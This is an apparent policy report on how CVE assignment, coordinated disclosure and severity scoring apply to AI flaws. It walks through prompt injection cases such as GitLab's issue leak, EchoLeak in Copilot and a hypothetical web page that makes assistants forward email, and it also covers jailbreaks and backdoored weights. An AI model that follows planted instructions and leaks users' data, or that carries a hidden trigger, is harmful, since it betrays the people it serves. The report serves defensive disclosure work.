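| Jailbreak | Rarely | The application or filter, if it has a specific bug |
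| Memorised training data | Depends on whose data it is | The application, or arguably the model |

**Unsafe loading.** Some model files can contain program code as well as the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The best-known example is pickle, a Python format. A framework that opens a malicious pickle file may run any commands the attacker put there. This flaw in the framework is an ordinary vulnerability, because it gives the attacker control of a machine and the supplier can change how the framework loads files. The malicious file doesn't get its own ID, because a CNA must not treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability.

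**Prompt injection** means planting text that a model then treats as an instruction. CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the software project host GitLab, is a clear example. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from Luxembourg's incident response centre, reproduces the full record. The flaw let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's list of tasks and problems. An outside researcher reported it through GitLab's bug bounty. GitLab, itself a CNA, reserved the ID in April 2024 and published the record in February 2025, listing three fixed versions. Every test is easy to apply here because an attacker could read private data and customers had an update to install.

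GitLab classified the flaw under CWE-1427, which covers products that build prompts in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing a user's text from the developer's instructions. The fault is therefore in how the application uses the model. GitLab's record doesn't identify the model, and both its references require permission to view, so a developer using the same model elsewhere would learn little from the record.

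Other CNAs have used CWE-1427. The security company Tenable assigned an ID to a flaw in the coding tool Windsurf, which would follow instructions hidden in a file name. That record does mention the model. Salesforce has two records for one coding product, each with a different fixed version, which is consistent with the rule on independently fixable flaws.

Someone who tampers with a model's training data can poison its weights with a backdoor, so that the model works normally until it encounters a hidden trigger. A CNA may treat a product as having a vulnerability if someone has modified it to be malicious. If a popular open model were poisoned this way, people could use the ID to identify which file to delete. A model its author built to be malicious is closer to ordinary malware and probably wouldn't qualify.

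Models that other people have adapted from the poisoned one are harder to handle, and a popular model could have hundreds of these adaptations. A CNA would have to decide whether they still share the vulnerable part, and it should assign them separate IDs if it isn't sure.

In model extraction, an attacker queries a model many times and uses the answers to copy its behaviour or recover some of its weights. No supplier can fully patch this, because the service exists to answer queries. A CVE ID might make sense if a bug exposed logits (the detailed scores behind each word the model chooses) that the supplier meant to hide. Even then, customers would have little to do, and the supplier could reasonably fix the bug without a CVE record.

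Most jailbreaks don't pass the first test. A user who persuades a chatbot to explain how to pick a lock gains some text but no access to anything, and the model's training to refuse was always an imperfect defence. A jailbreak does pass if it gives the user new powers, such as getting a shop's assistant to issue refunds the user has no right to. It may also pass if it exploits a specific bug, such as a filter that stops checking after a certain number of words. If a supplier chooses to call a jailbreak a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree.

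Models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and reproduce them. If a passage came from a public web page, this usually reveals no secret. But if a company trains an assistant on its customers' support requests, and the assistant recites one customer's request to another, the flaw should qualify for a CVE ID because it is a loss of confidentiality in a product and the customers need to know about it. It is less clear whether the CVE record should name the assistant or the model inside it.

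### Should a model ever have a CVE ID?

NVIDIA thinks a flaw in an AI model should almost never get a CVE ID. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model is a file of numbers that does nothing until other software loads it, so the vulnerabilities are in that software.

NVIDIA compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents bit by bit with carefully written queries. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that let the queries through.

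NVIDIA would give a model a CVE ID only if the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and the problem is specific enough to that model that an ID would help users find and fix it. It would not assign IDs for extraction, memorised data or jailbreaks, because any model with unrestricted access is open to such attacks. It makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned weights, though it thinks checking where data and models come from is often a better remedy.

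The argument works well for GitLab's flaw, where the attacker used the application's access to reach private data. It works less well for memorised data. One protection NVIDIA suggests is differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one record. NVIDIA describes it as a system-level protection, but developers usually apply it while training the model. If the fix is a new model, users need to know which old one to stop using, and a CVE Record could identify it.

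NVIDIA also uses a narrower definition of a vulnerability than the CVE Program does. NVIDIA's definition requires a weakness that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. It omits the broader half of the CVE Program's definition, which covers behaviours that violate an implicit security policy. A model's behaviour could fall under that half even if nobody could identify a faulty line of code.

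NVIDIA's second question is a good practical test, though it isn't one of the CVE Program's. A record that a particular model can be jailbroken would help almost nobody, since people already assume that all models can be.

The CVE Program's own AI Working Group reached a similar view. In October 2025 it presented a draft playbook for companies releasing AI products, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). The draft focused on unsafe model loading and prompt injection, and the group stressed that most problems arise in applications, not in the models. Board members wanted the draft to distinguish more clearly between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits. They hadn't decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and they liked the idea of adding worked examples to the CVE website.

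The group doesn't appear to have published a final version since. Until it does, two CNAs could reasonably give different answers about the same AI flaw. Roots may issue extra guidance for particular technologies, so in the meantime one could issue guidance on AI flaws for the CNAs it oversees.

Others worry more about the flaws that this approach leaves without an ID. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post from a security vendor, argues that AI-specific problems take longer to fix because they lack identifiers like CVE's. The Ray case is better evidence than the post, because scans missed the disputed interface while attackers were using it. But an ID helps in this way only if a scan can find something that a user can change. It would do much less for a hosted model that gives biased answers. Such flaws may still need IDs, but whether CVE should provide them is a separate question.

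*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) gives the best count of AI-related vulnerabilities already in CVE. Maugeri built a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025, in which one agent proposes a label and another criticises it. The system put each CVE into one of three groups: unrelated to AI, ordinary vulnerabilities in the software that AI products depend on, and attacks aimed at the AI itself. It then sorted the last group using a NIST list of attack types.

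About 1.57% of the CVEs, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. About two-thirds of these (1.05% of the total) were ordinary software vulnerabilities, and the rest (0.52%, or some 670) involved attacks on the AI. CNAs began disclosing more vulnerabilities of the second kind in 2024, though several of NIST's attack types remained rare.

Even a low error rate could have inflated the smaller figure, because the group is a tiny share of all the CVEs. If the agents had wrongly included one in 200 unrelated CVEs, they would have added about 630 false entries, nearly as many as the study counted in the whole group.

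The split is consistent with NVIDIA's view that most AI vulnerabilities are in the surrounding software, but it doesn't prove that view, because the CVE list contains only the flaws that CNAs accepted. If CNAs routinely turn away reports about models, the list will contain few model flaws, however many exist.

### The pilot for AI companies that find bugs

In summer 2026 the CVE Program announced a trial for AI companies whose models find bugs in other people's software, because these models find so many. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of affected software. Those findings had led to 733 published identifiers, including both CVE IDs and GitHub's own advisory numbers (Anthropic, 2026).

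The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* adds requirements to the normal rules. Most of them are meant to stop an AI company from naming bugs that somebody else should name:

- If the supplier is a CNA, or the CVE Program's public list of CNAs names the supplier under another CNA, the AI company must not assign an ID.
- If the product's security policy sends reporters to a particular CNA, the AI company must work with that CNA, unless restrictive terms make this impossible.
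- When it contacts the supplier, the AI company must explain that the supplier can have a CNA of its choice assign the ID. If the supplier isn't a CNA and no other CNA has acted after 72 hours, the AI company can assign the ID and publish the record.

The 72-hour rule is best read as a limit on how long the AI company must wait for someone else to claim the ID. Read alone, it would let the company publish a bug three days after telling a volunteer maintainer, but participants must also notify maintainers before any public disclosure and avoid exposing bugs that have no fix.

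Participants must also check for duplicate and overlapping findings, have a person validate each finding, and provide evidence that others can reproduce. They should suggest a fix where they can, unless the maintainer has said they don't want suggestions. If an attack would work only in an unsupported or unrealistic setup, they shouldn't assign an ID.

The trial runs for six months. The CVE Program will then review the results, risks, extra work and value to people who use CVE Records, and may continue, change or end the trial. The published terms don't name any participants. In early August, a CISA official described the trial as recently announced, so the review is unlikely to finish before early 2027. The CVE Program's board has already asked a small group to look at CNA scopes, duplicates and who gets credit for a find, all of which AI-assisted discovery has complicated.

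Programmes that collect flaws in AI products could copy parts of the trial, even though the trial isn't about those flaws. The scope check is the easiest part to copy. Before AVID gives an entry a new number, an editor could look for an existing CVE ID and use that as the entry's main name. The normal CNA rules recommend asking each requester whether they have already gone to another CNA, and an AI incident programme could also borrow that question by adding one line to its form.

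CVE researchers have also tried "dibs", an experimental GitHub channel for coordinating who assigns certain IDs, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*. It is meant to cut delays and stop two CNAs from both assigning IDs to the same vulnerability. Editors at different AI incident databases could do something similar when a big story breaks, with one writing the main account and the others linking to it.

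The 72-hour rule would be harder to copy because it depends on a public list of CNAs and their scopes, which shows who should act first. AI flaws have no equivalent list. A programme could still give a developer a fixed period to open its own record before the programme opens one, but three days would often be too short because a developer may have to run a model thousands of times to confirm a behaviour that appears only occasionally.

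## How CSIRTs and coordinators triage AI reports

Before anyone can fix an AI flaw or give it an ID, somebody has to confirm that it exists and work out whose products have it. When the supplier can't or won't do this alone, a coordinator such as CERT/CC may take on the job.

A researcher got three companies' AI assistants to forward a user's private email by hiding a sentence in a web page. She needs a coordinator, and her report has most of the features that make AI flaws slow to handle.

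### Getting a case opened

A reporter starts with a form in VINCE, the platform where CERT/CC discusses cases with reporters and suppliers. According to CERT/CC's *Case Handling*, she receives a report number by email, and her report stays "pending" while the coordinators decide whether to take it. During this time, they can ask her questions and she can add files. If she wants to stay anonymous, CISA allows her to register with a name and email address that don't identify her.

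CERT/CC doesn't take every case. It considers, among other things, whether a vulnerability affects several suppliers, whether the reporter and supplier need a mediator, and whether the supplier has fixed something critical without clearly documenting it. Her report meets the first criterion.

The coordinator also has to check that the report is new. Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), a set of slides about CISA's disclosure team, explains that analysts look for existing CVEs and search old cases and publications before they open a case. That search can easily miss an earlier report of an AI flaw, because many AI flaws never get a CVE ID. Analysts should also search AVID and the AI Incident Database.

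A coordinator may handle an AI flaw even if the flaw wouldn't get a CVE ID. The US law that CISA works under defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A model's safeguards are arguably a security control, so CISA could coordinate the disclosure of a serious jailbreak that no CNA would accept. The biased hiring model wouldn't meet this definition, because its bias doesn't help anyone defeat a security control.

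CERT/CC can get help with AI reports from the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), which is part of the same institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The university launched AISIRT in August 2023 and modelled it on a CSIRT. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024), the team includes system administrators, network engineers, threat researchers and machine-learning specialists, under a lead who can explain technical findings to the people affected. At first it focused on AI systems that defence and national security organisations use.

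At a security conference in 2024, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill described the team's first six months. They had concluded that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities, and that existing security processes were mature enough to build on. But the complexity of AI systems made triage and diagnosis harder, and tools for finding the vulnerabilities weren't ready. McIlvenny expected at least 20% of the team's structure to change.

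Part of that account is out of date, although the difficulty with triage remains. AI tools now find thousands of vulnerabilities in ordinary software, and AISIRT no longer looks only at defence systems. AISIRT and CERT/CC review the reports that reach VINCE from FLARE-AI, a public form that can send one report to several organisations.

### Confirming a flaw that comes and goes

CISA's analysts ask the supplier to validate a report, and a laboratory can assess the technical impact if necessary. CERT/CC also asks the supplier whether the reported vulnerability is real, and asks for reasons if the supplier thinks it isn't.

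This works well when a bug behaves the same way every time, but a language model can give different answers to the same input. Suppose the hidden sentence works on one assistant once in every 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, a supplier that tries it ten times has about a 90% chance of missing the flaw. It would need roughly 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An attacker can put the sentence on thousands of web pages, so the attack can succeed even if most attempts fail.

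The same arithmetic applies to testing a fix. If the supplier's change reduces the success rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000, a test of 300 attempts will find nothing about three-quarters of the time. The supplier could then report in good faith that it had removed the flaw, when it had only made it less frequent.

The researcher should therefore state how many times she tried the attack and how many times it worked, along with the model version, the date and the exact text of the page. The supplier should do the same when it replies, because "we couldn't reproduce this" means little without the number of attempts. A coordinator that gets these details from both sides can often settle the disagreement without running the model itself.

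The supplier can also look for the cause in its logs. If they show that the assistant read the page and then called its email tool, that one recorded case may be better evidence than hundreds of new attempts to reproduce it.

### Finding the suppliers and getting an answer

The researcher tested three assistants, but other companies may have built products on the same models. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, McIlvenny says that someone who finds a problem in one system usually doesn't check whether other suppliers share it. Her team can check, and can then issue CVE IDs and public notes that reach the affected companies and users.

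The coordinator has to know which products contain which models, and this is difficult even with ordinary software. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum on AI-assisted bug-finding, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat described how inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in a component to the products that include it. The maker of an AI assistant may not even disclose whose model it uses.

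After opening a case in VINCE, the coordinator can add each supplier it has identified. A company that hears about the case from someone already involved can ask to join if it has the case's tracking number. The suppliers, the reporter and the coordinators share one discussion, and any participant can also write to the coordinators privately. Each supplier then marks its status as affected, unaffected or unknown, and can add a statement for publication.

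Some suppliers will have no contact for a coordinator to invite. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies, up to August 2025, and found no reporting channel at 96 of them, not even a security email address. A channel was missing at 8% of the companies that provide models, compared with 68% of those that sell data science and machine-learning platforms.

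Only 48 of the companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. How a company described a flaw made a large difference to whether it accepted reports of it:

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
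| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, and they count only the policies that mention each type. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still act on a report. Piao and colleagues give the example of Cursor, which makes a coding tool and has fixed a prompt injection flaw.

The reasons for excluding reports are more worrying, because several describe ordinary features of AI flaws. Five companies exclude problems that people can't reproduce. Meta's wording is "cannot consistently be reproduced", which could exclude the hidden sentence that works once in 100 attempts. Two exclude flaws they can't patch, and seven exclude behaviour they expect from a model.

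A coordinator can avoid some of these exclusions by describing the result first. A report that begins "A stranger can read your customers' email" is about access to data, which none of these policies exclude. If the same report begins with "prompt injection", four of the policies give the supplier a reason to close it.

That won't help with problems that have no security impact. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted such problems as vulnerability reports. The database relies on news, so it probably over-represents these problems compared with security failures that get little publicity. Even so, a security coordinator will often find that a supplier has no team ready to receive reports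 of the kinds of problems an AI incident database collects.

Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to its developer or tell reporters which model they use and where to send the report. Forwarding is better for the researcher, who would otherwise have to repeat the whole process. But the company should tell the researcher and the coordinator when it forwards a report. Otherwise the developer may treat it as a new finding, and two sets of people may negotiate different publication dates.

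### Embargoes without a patch

An embargo on an ordinary software vulnerability usually lasts until a patch is ready. An AI developer may have nothing comparable to release. It could retrain the model, filter its inputs or remove some of its tools, but each of these might only make the attack less likely to work.

The three companies in the researcher's case might each respond differently. One could stop its assistant from sending email after reading a web page, a change that would take two days. Another could wait three months for its next model. If the first company announces its change, attackers will have a good idea of what to try against the other two.

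The coordinator should try to agree on one date and on what each company must do by then. The company waiting for a new model should temporarily limit the email tool by that date, so that its users don't have to wait three months for protection. If a supplier won't cooperate, CISA can still publish after 45 days, and slow retraining shouldn't be a reason to give an AI supplier an open-ended extension. CERT/CC may also publish early if it has significant evidence that attackers are already using the vulnerability.

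Cases with many parties were already complicated before AI, so *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) proposed a formal protocol for them. AI adds more parties because one model can be inside hundreds of products. Each extra company that joins an embargo increases the risk of a leak, so the coordinator may do better to tell the model's developer and the makers of the largest affected products first, and the rest shortly before publication.

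People in the field already know that hidden text can mislead an AI assistant, so an embargo on the general idea protects nobody. The embargo should cover only the exact text that works, the products it works on and any detail that makes the attack more reliable.

### Publishing, and fixes that nobody announced

Near the end of the process, CERT/CC shares a draft of its public note and the expected publication date with the parties. The note includes each supplier's status and statement, and the coordinators can add their own comments.

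The company that runs a hosted model can change it at any time without telling anyone. A researcher who retries an attack may find that it no longer works. She can't tell whether the company fixed the flaw, blocked her exact wording or replaced the model for another reason, or whether the attack failed by chance. She should try several variations, enough times that chance is an unlikely explanation for failure, and the coordinator should ask the company what it changed and when.

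A status of affected, unaffected or unknown doesn't show when users were exposed. A company that fixed its assistant last week could accurately call the current version unaffected, even if users' email had been exposed for a month before the fix. CERT/CC's added comments are a good place to give those dates. For an open model that people have downloaded, the note should name the version to replace, because the developer can't change their copies.

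Suppliers should publish their own accounts where anyone can read them. CPO Magazine reports that disclosure guidance from July 2026 recommends publishing in a standard machine-readable format on a page without a login or paywall. GitLab's references for its prompt injection flaw don't meet this recommendation because access to them is restricted.

### A system with too many reports

The people who would handle the researcher's report are already busy with ordinary bugs. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the CVE Program's forum on 30 July, where some participants said the number of reports they received had increased tenfold or more. They complained of duplicates, false positives and bugs with no security impact, and named triage as the main bottleneck.

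Ken Williams of Broadcom said duplicates can arise when a company finds a vulnerability with its own AI tools and outsiders report it months later. Speakers also described AI-written reports that contained invented evidence or mentioned files that don't exist. Several participants said obviously bad reports were becoming less common, but this doesn't necessarily save time, because a well-written report can still be wrong and takes longer to reject.

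Routing reports is also a problem. Daniel Larson of CISA explained that a CNA of last resort relies on the supplier's knowledge of a product, and that overloaded suppliers may not validate a finding in time. If nobody knows who is responsible, the CNA may have to assign a CVE ID with incomplete information and transfer the record when the right owner is found.

The forum's polls are weak evidence of how common any of this is. Participants chose to attend an event about AI-assisted bug-finding, and 49% of those polled worked on receiving and validating reports, so they were likely to feel the strain. The organisers treated the polls as a beta test. A minority reported no meaningful change, and some said AI helped them reproduce bugs and write records faster. The forum is better evidence of the kinds of problems triage teams face, because people from different parts of the system described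 the same ones.

Most of this concerned bugs that AI finds in other software. But an AI flaw that takes hundreds of attempts to confirm will join the same queue, and a tired analyst may well close simpler cases first. AI incident programmes could help by checking reports before they forward them. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, presented MINT, a tool that checks whether the files named in a report exist, assesses the report against the project's security policy and writes a summary for a person to review. A similar tool for AI reports could check that the named model version exists, then run the reported input a few hundred times and attach the results.

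### Gold Eagle

The US government is responding to the surge in reports with a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse with help from other agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop participants from scanning the same software twice, find and validate vulnerabilities, and decide which fixes matter most.

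Gold Eagle launched on 14 July, and a senior official said that day that it was already taking in and validating vulnerabilities, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A month later, CISA explained how it fits with the existing system. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, reports that Gold Eagle takes in reports, helps validate them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE.

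Gold Eagle therefore comes before the coordinator and doesn't replace it. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, quotes CISA's instruction to keep using VINCE for "traditional vulnerability disclosure". The alert adds that a company under attack should still report the attack through the usual incident channels.

It is much less clear whether Gold Eagle accepts flaws in AI products. The order refers only to "software vulnerabilities", and CISA's description refers to "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting", which is about how somebody found a bug, not which product has it. An AI framework that runs malicious code from a model file has a software vulnerability, so a report about it should fit. The flaw the researcher found might fit, because the assistants are software and a stranger can use them to read private email. Nothing in the order suggests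 that Gold Eagle would take a jailbreak, a biased hiring model or dangerous medical advice.

Until the government says otherwise, people should assume that Gold Eagle is for bugs that AI finds in software, and should report flaws in AI products directly to the supplier or a coordinator. Carnegie Mellon University describes FLARE-AI and the organisations connected to it as "positioned to be links" in the government's reporting chain, but this description expresses a hope about the future and doesn't mean that Gold Eagle takes their reports.

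On 17 September, CISA moved to VINCE-NT, a new version of its vulnerability reporting platform that it manages itself. *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VINCE-NT is supposed to improve triage, automate parts of publication and better support cases with several suppliers. CISA planned to move active cases over the following weeks and leave inactive ones on the old platform. Anyone who reports to CISA should now use VINCE-NT.

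An AI programme that reports to VINCE automatically needs to check that reports meant for CISA still arrive. Someone looking for an earlier report of the same flaw may also have to search both platforms, since a closed case from 2025 won't be on the new platform.

### Will Gold Eagle help?

Many security specialists doubt the need for a state clearinghouse. Alex Stamos, of the security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was doing the job well and the government didn't need to step in. He would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress had already assigned this work and which has since lost many staff and partnerships. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (June 2026) argued that decentralised disclosure works better, and that a state clearinghouse would give the government more access to companies' algorithms and model weights.

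Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, has more practical objections. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she argues that a clearinghouse can prevent duplicate scanning only among its participants. She thinks a central store of unpatched vulnerabilities is an obvious target for attackers. She also told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC doesn't have enough funded analysts for a programme of this size.

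Paul Ruggiero, of CERT/CC's parent institute, told the same outlet that VINCE will use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports before they reach CERT/CC. This partly answers the staffing objection, because analysts would see fewer bad reports. But somebody still has to persuade suppliers to act, and better filtering could even leave CERT/CC with more real cases to coordinate. On the risk of a break-in, officials said at the launch that they were creating a way to distribute vulnerabilities without leaks, so they had begun collecting them before it was finished.

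Dan Lorenc of Chainguard, a software security company, thinks the worry about validation is "probably a bit outdated" because organisations have learned to use models to separate real flaws from nonsense. Three weeks earlier, participants in the CVE forum had described false positives as one of their main burdens. Both could be right if well-equipped companies can now filter their own findings while volunteer maintainers still receive unfiltered ones from everyone else. In that case, Gold Eagle would be most useful to the volunteers.

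Moussouris agrees that it could be valuable if it validates reports, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected. She doesn't think finding bugs was ever the bottleneck. In July she pointed out that Anthropic's public dashboard showed patches for only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid bugs the company had reported. She also noted that Anthropic hadn't kept the dashboard up to date, so the true number of patches was probably higher. The gap is still large enough to support her point.

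Gold Eagle also competes with efforts launched by the Linux Foundation, Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat to coordinate or fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reported in July that the government hadn't named Gold Eagle's participants, though Anthropic had said it would take part. Companies may also hesitate because Gold Eagle relies on a 2015 law that protects them from liability when they share threat information, and that law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. A company should check whether the law is still in force before sharing anything.

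For flaws in AI products, Gold Eagle's scope matters more than the sceptics' arguments. Even a well-funded Gold Eagle would do little for the researcher if it turned out to accept only conventional bugs. She needs an analyst who can run a model hundreds of times and knows whom to call at three AI companies. AISIRT and CERT/CC are closer to providing that, and funding their analysts would probably help people who report AI flaws more than another intake system would.

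### Handing a case over and getting it back

Suppose the researcher had sent her report to an AI incident programme instead. The programme can't fix the assistants, and publishing her report immediately would show attackers how to read people's email. It needs to hand the case over, and to do that well it must decide in advance what to send and what to hold back.

The programme should handle reports of attacks in progress first. If a report shows that an intruder is inside a system, or contains working passwords, the programme should contact the affected organisation or its CSIRT privately on the same day, without waiting for an editor to decide whether the event counts as an AI incident.

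If a report describes an exploitable flaw that has no fix, the programme should send it to the supplier at once. It should also send the report to a coordinator if several suppliers are affected or the supplier has no working channel. The programme's reporting form should ask for permission to share the report in this way, so that seeking consent later doesn't cause a delay. The programme should pass on the original evidence rather than a summary, including the exact input, the model version, the dates and the number of attempts. It should also say whether the reporter plans to publish and whom they have already told.

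While the case is open, the programme should withhold the text of the attack, the settings that make it work and the names of products that remain exposed. It should never publish passwords or victims' private data. If the news has already covered the event, the programme can publish an entry that describes who was harmed and how they were affected, but omits the attack method. It has no reason to delay records of bias or bad advice that an attacker couldn't use.

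The programme should also keep its own copy of the case. The coordinator will be interested in the vulnerability, and may have no use for an account of how the email leak affected the person whose messages went to a stranger. The programme should ask for the coordinator's case number and expected publication date, and then act on what happens:

| What happens | What the AI programme should do |
|---|---|
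| The coordinator declines the case | Take it back at once, write to the suppliers directly and decide on a publication date with the reporter |
| The coordinator publishes | Publish the full record, with the public note and any CVE IDs |
| The supplier changes a hosted model without an announcement | Ask the coordinator for the date of the change, test again and then publish |
| The supplier says it isn't a vulnerability | Ask for the reason, and publish it as a flaw once the coordinator closes the case |
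| Attackers start using the flaw | Tell the coordinator, and agree on an early warning that helps users protect themselves |
| Nobody replies | Ask again after two weeks, and reconsider publication after 45 days |

The two-week reminder is useful because Moussouris expects that, without more money, reports in VINCE could wait weeks or months for an analyst. The 45-day period matches CISA's timetable. If the programme publishes after 45 days, it should start with a warning that tells users what to switch off, and keep the working attack private for longer.

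A coordinator's work is usually finished once it has published and the suppliers have responded. But a flaw in an AI model may come back, because retraining can undo an earlier improvement without the developer noticing. The AI programme should keep the researcher's test, run it on each major new version of the three assistants, and report the flaw again if it returns.

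## Scoring severity and the chance of exploitation

Security teams with hundreds of open reports have to decide which to handle first, and most start with a score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's technical severity from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will exploit it in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that leads to an action, such as fixing the bug at once or leaving it for the next routine update.

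None of these scores measures how much harm an incident did. A vulnerability can score 9.3 without hurting anyone, and a chatbot whose medical advice puts someone in hospital may have no score.

### A CVSS score worked by hand

EchoLeak is the nickname of CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's email and files. An attacker could send someone an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, it could read the email, follow the instructions and leak private data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and published the CVE Record in June 2025.

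A CVSS 3.1 base score depends on eight choices, most of which have a fixed numerical value. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, reproduces both Microsoft's choices and the NVD's, which differ on scope and integrity.

| Metric | What the scorer decides | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must be | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
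| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| User interaction | Whether a victim must do something | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Scope | Whether the damage reaches beyond the vulnerable component | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | How much secret data leaks | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
| Integrity | How much the attacker can alter | Low (0.22) | None (0) |
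| Availability | How much the attacker can disrupt | None (0) | None (0) |

The first four values give the exploitability:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The last three combine so that each extra kind of loss adds less than it would alone:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

Because Microsoft chose "changed" for scope, the impact is:

7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717

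A changed scope also multiplies the total by 1.08:

1.08 × (3.887 + 4.717) = 9.292

CVSS scores round up to one decimal place, so Microsoft's score is 9.3, or "critical". A simpler formula applies to the NVD's choices. The impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595, and adding 3.887 gives 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5, or "high". A company that fixes critical vulnerabilities first would treat the same flaw differently depending on which score it used.

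Both scores are defensible. Copilot reads mail and files that other services store, so Microsoft could reasonably say that the damage reached beyond Copilot. Changing only the scope in the NVD's scoring would give 8.6, and changing only the integrity value would give 8.2. Microsoft and the NVD agree that the attack required no user interaction, but that is also open to argument, because the victim had to use Copilot, though not click on anything. Counting that use as user interaction would reduce Microsoft's score to 8.2.

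Microsoft's vector (the string of letters that records these choices) also includes three optional values, for an unproven exploit, an official fix and a confirmed report. Together they lower the score from 9.3 to 8.1. "The CVSS score" of EchoLeak could therefore mean 9.3, 8.1 or 7.5.

Scorers often disagree. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) reports that its own evaluators, working independently, reached consistent scores only 12% of the time. NIST replied that its analysts train for several months and that it double-checks every score, so trained analysts probably agree more often. But NVD analysts have only public information, while a supplier may have unpublished information about its product.

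FIRST, the association of incident response teams that maintains CVSS, released version 4.0 in November 2023. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, says the new version replaces scope with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and damage to other systems. Under version 4.0, Microsoft and the NVD would have to state where they thought the damage occurred. The new version also adds a middle value for user interaction, "passive", for a victim who only does something ordinary, which fits EchoLeak well.

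FIRST built the CVSS 4.0 scores by sorting the possible combinations of metric values into groups and having experts rank them, so there is no short formula to work out by hand. A 4.0 score isn't an updated 3.1 score, and a database shouldn't rank one against the other. Microsoft's record has no 4.0 score, and *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists one as "pending analysis".

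### Two flaws that CVSS doesn't fit

Suppose a jailbreak gets a chatbot to explain how to make a dangerous chemical, but succeeds only once in 100 attempts. Three of the metrics are easy to score because the attacker can do this over the internet, without special access or any action by a victim.

Attack complexity is harder to score. "Low" means that the attacker can expect repeatable success, but no single attempt can be relied on to work. "High" implies effort or luck, but a script can make 300 attempts unattended. CVSS 4.0 handles this better, because its "attack requirements" metric has a value for attacks that may need several tries. But the same value would cover both an attack that works half the time and one that works once in 10,000 attempts.

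The impact metrics have no sensible value here. The chatbot hasn't leaked anyone's secrets or stopped working, and the attacker has altered only a reply in their own conversation. If the scorer chooses "none" for confidentiality, integrity and availability, the score is 0.0. If the scorer counts the bypassed refusals as a loss of integrity, the score could be 5.3 or 7.5 with low attack complexity, and 3.7 or 5.9 with high, depending on how serious they judge the loss to be. The scores would be the same if the chatbot had explained something less harmful, such as how to pick a lock.

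CVSS works better when a jailbreak gives the attacker real power, such as making a shop's assistant issue refunds to strangers. That is a clear loss of integrity, so the scorer can rate the jailbreak like any other flaw.

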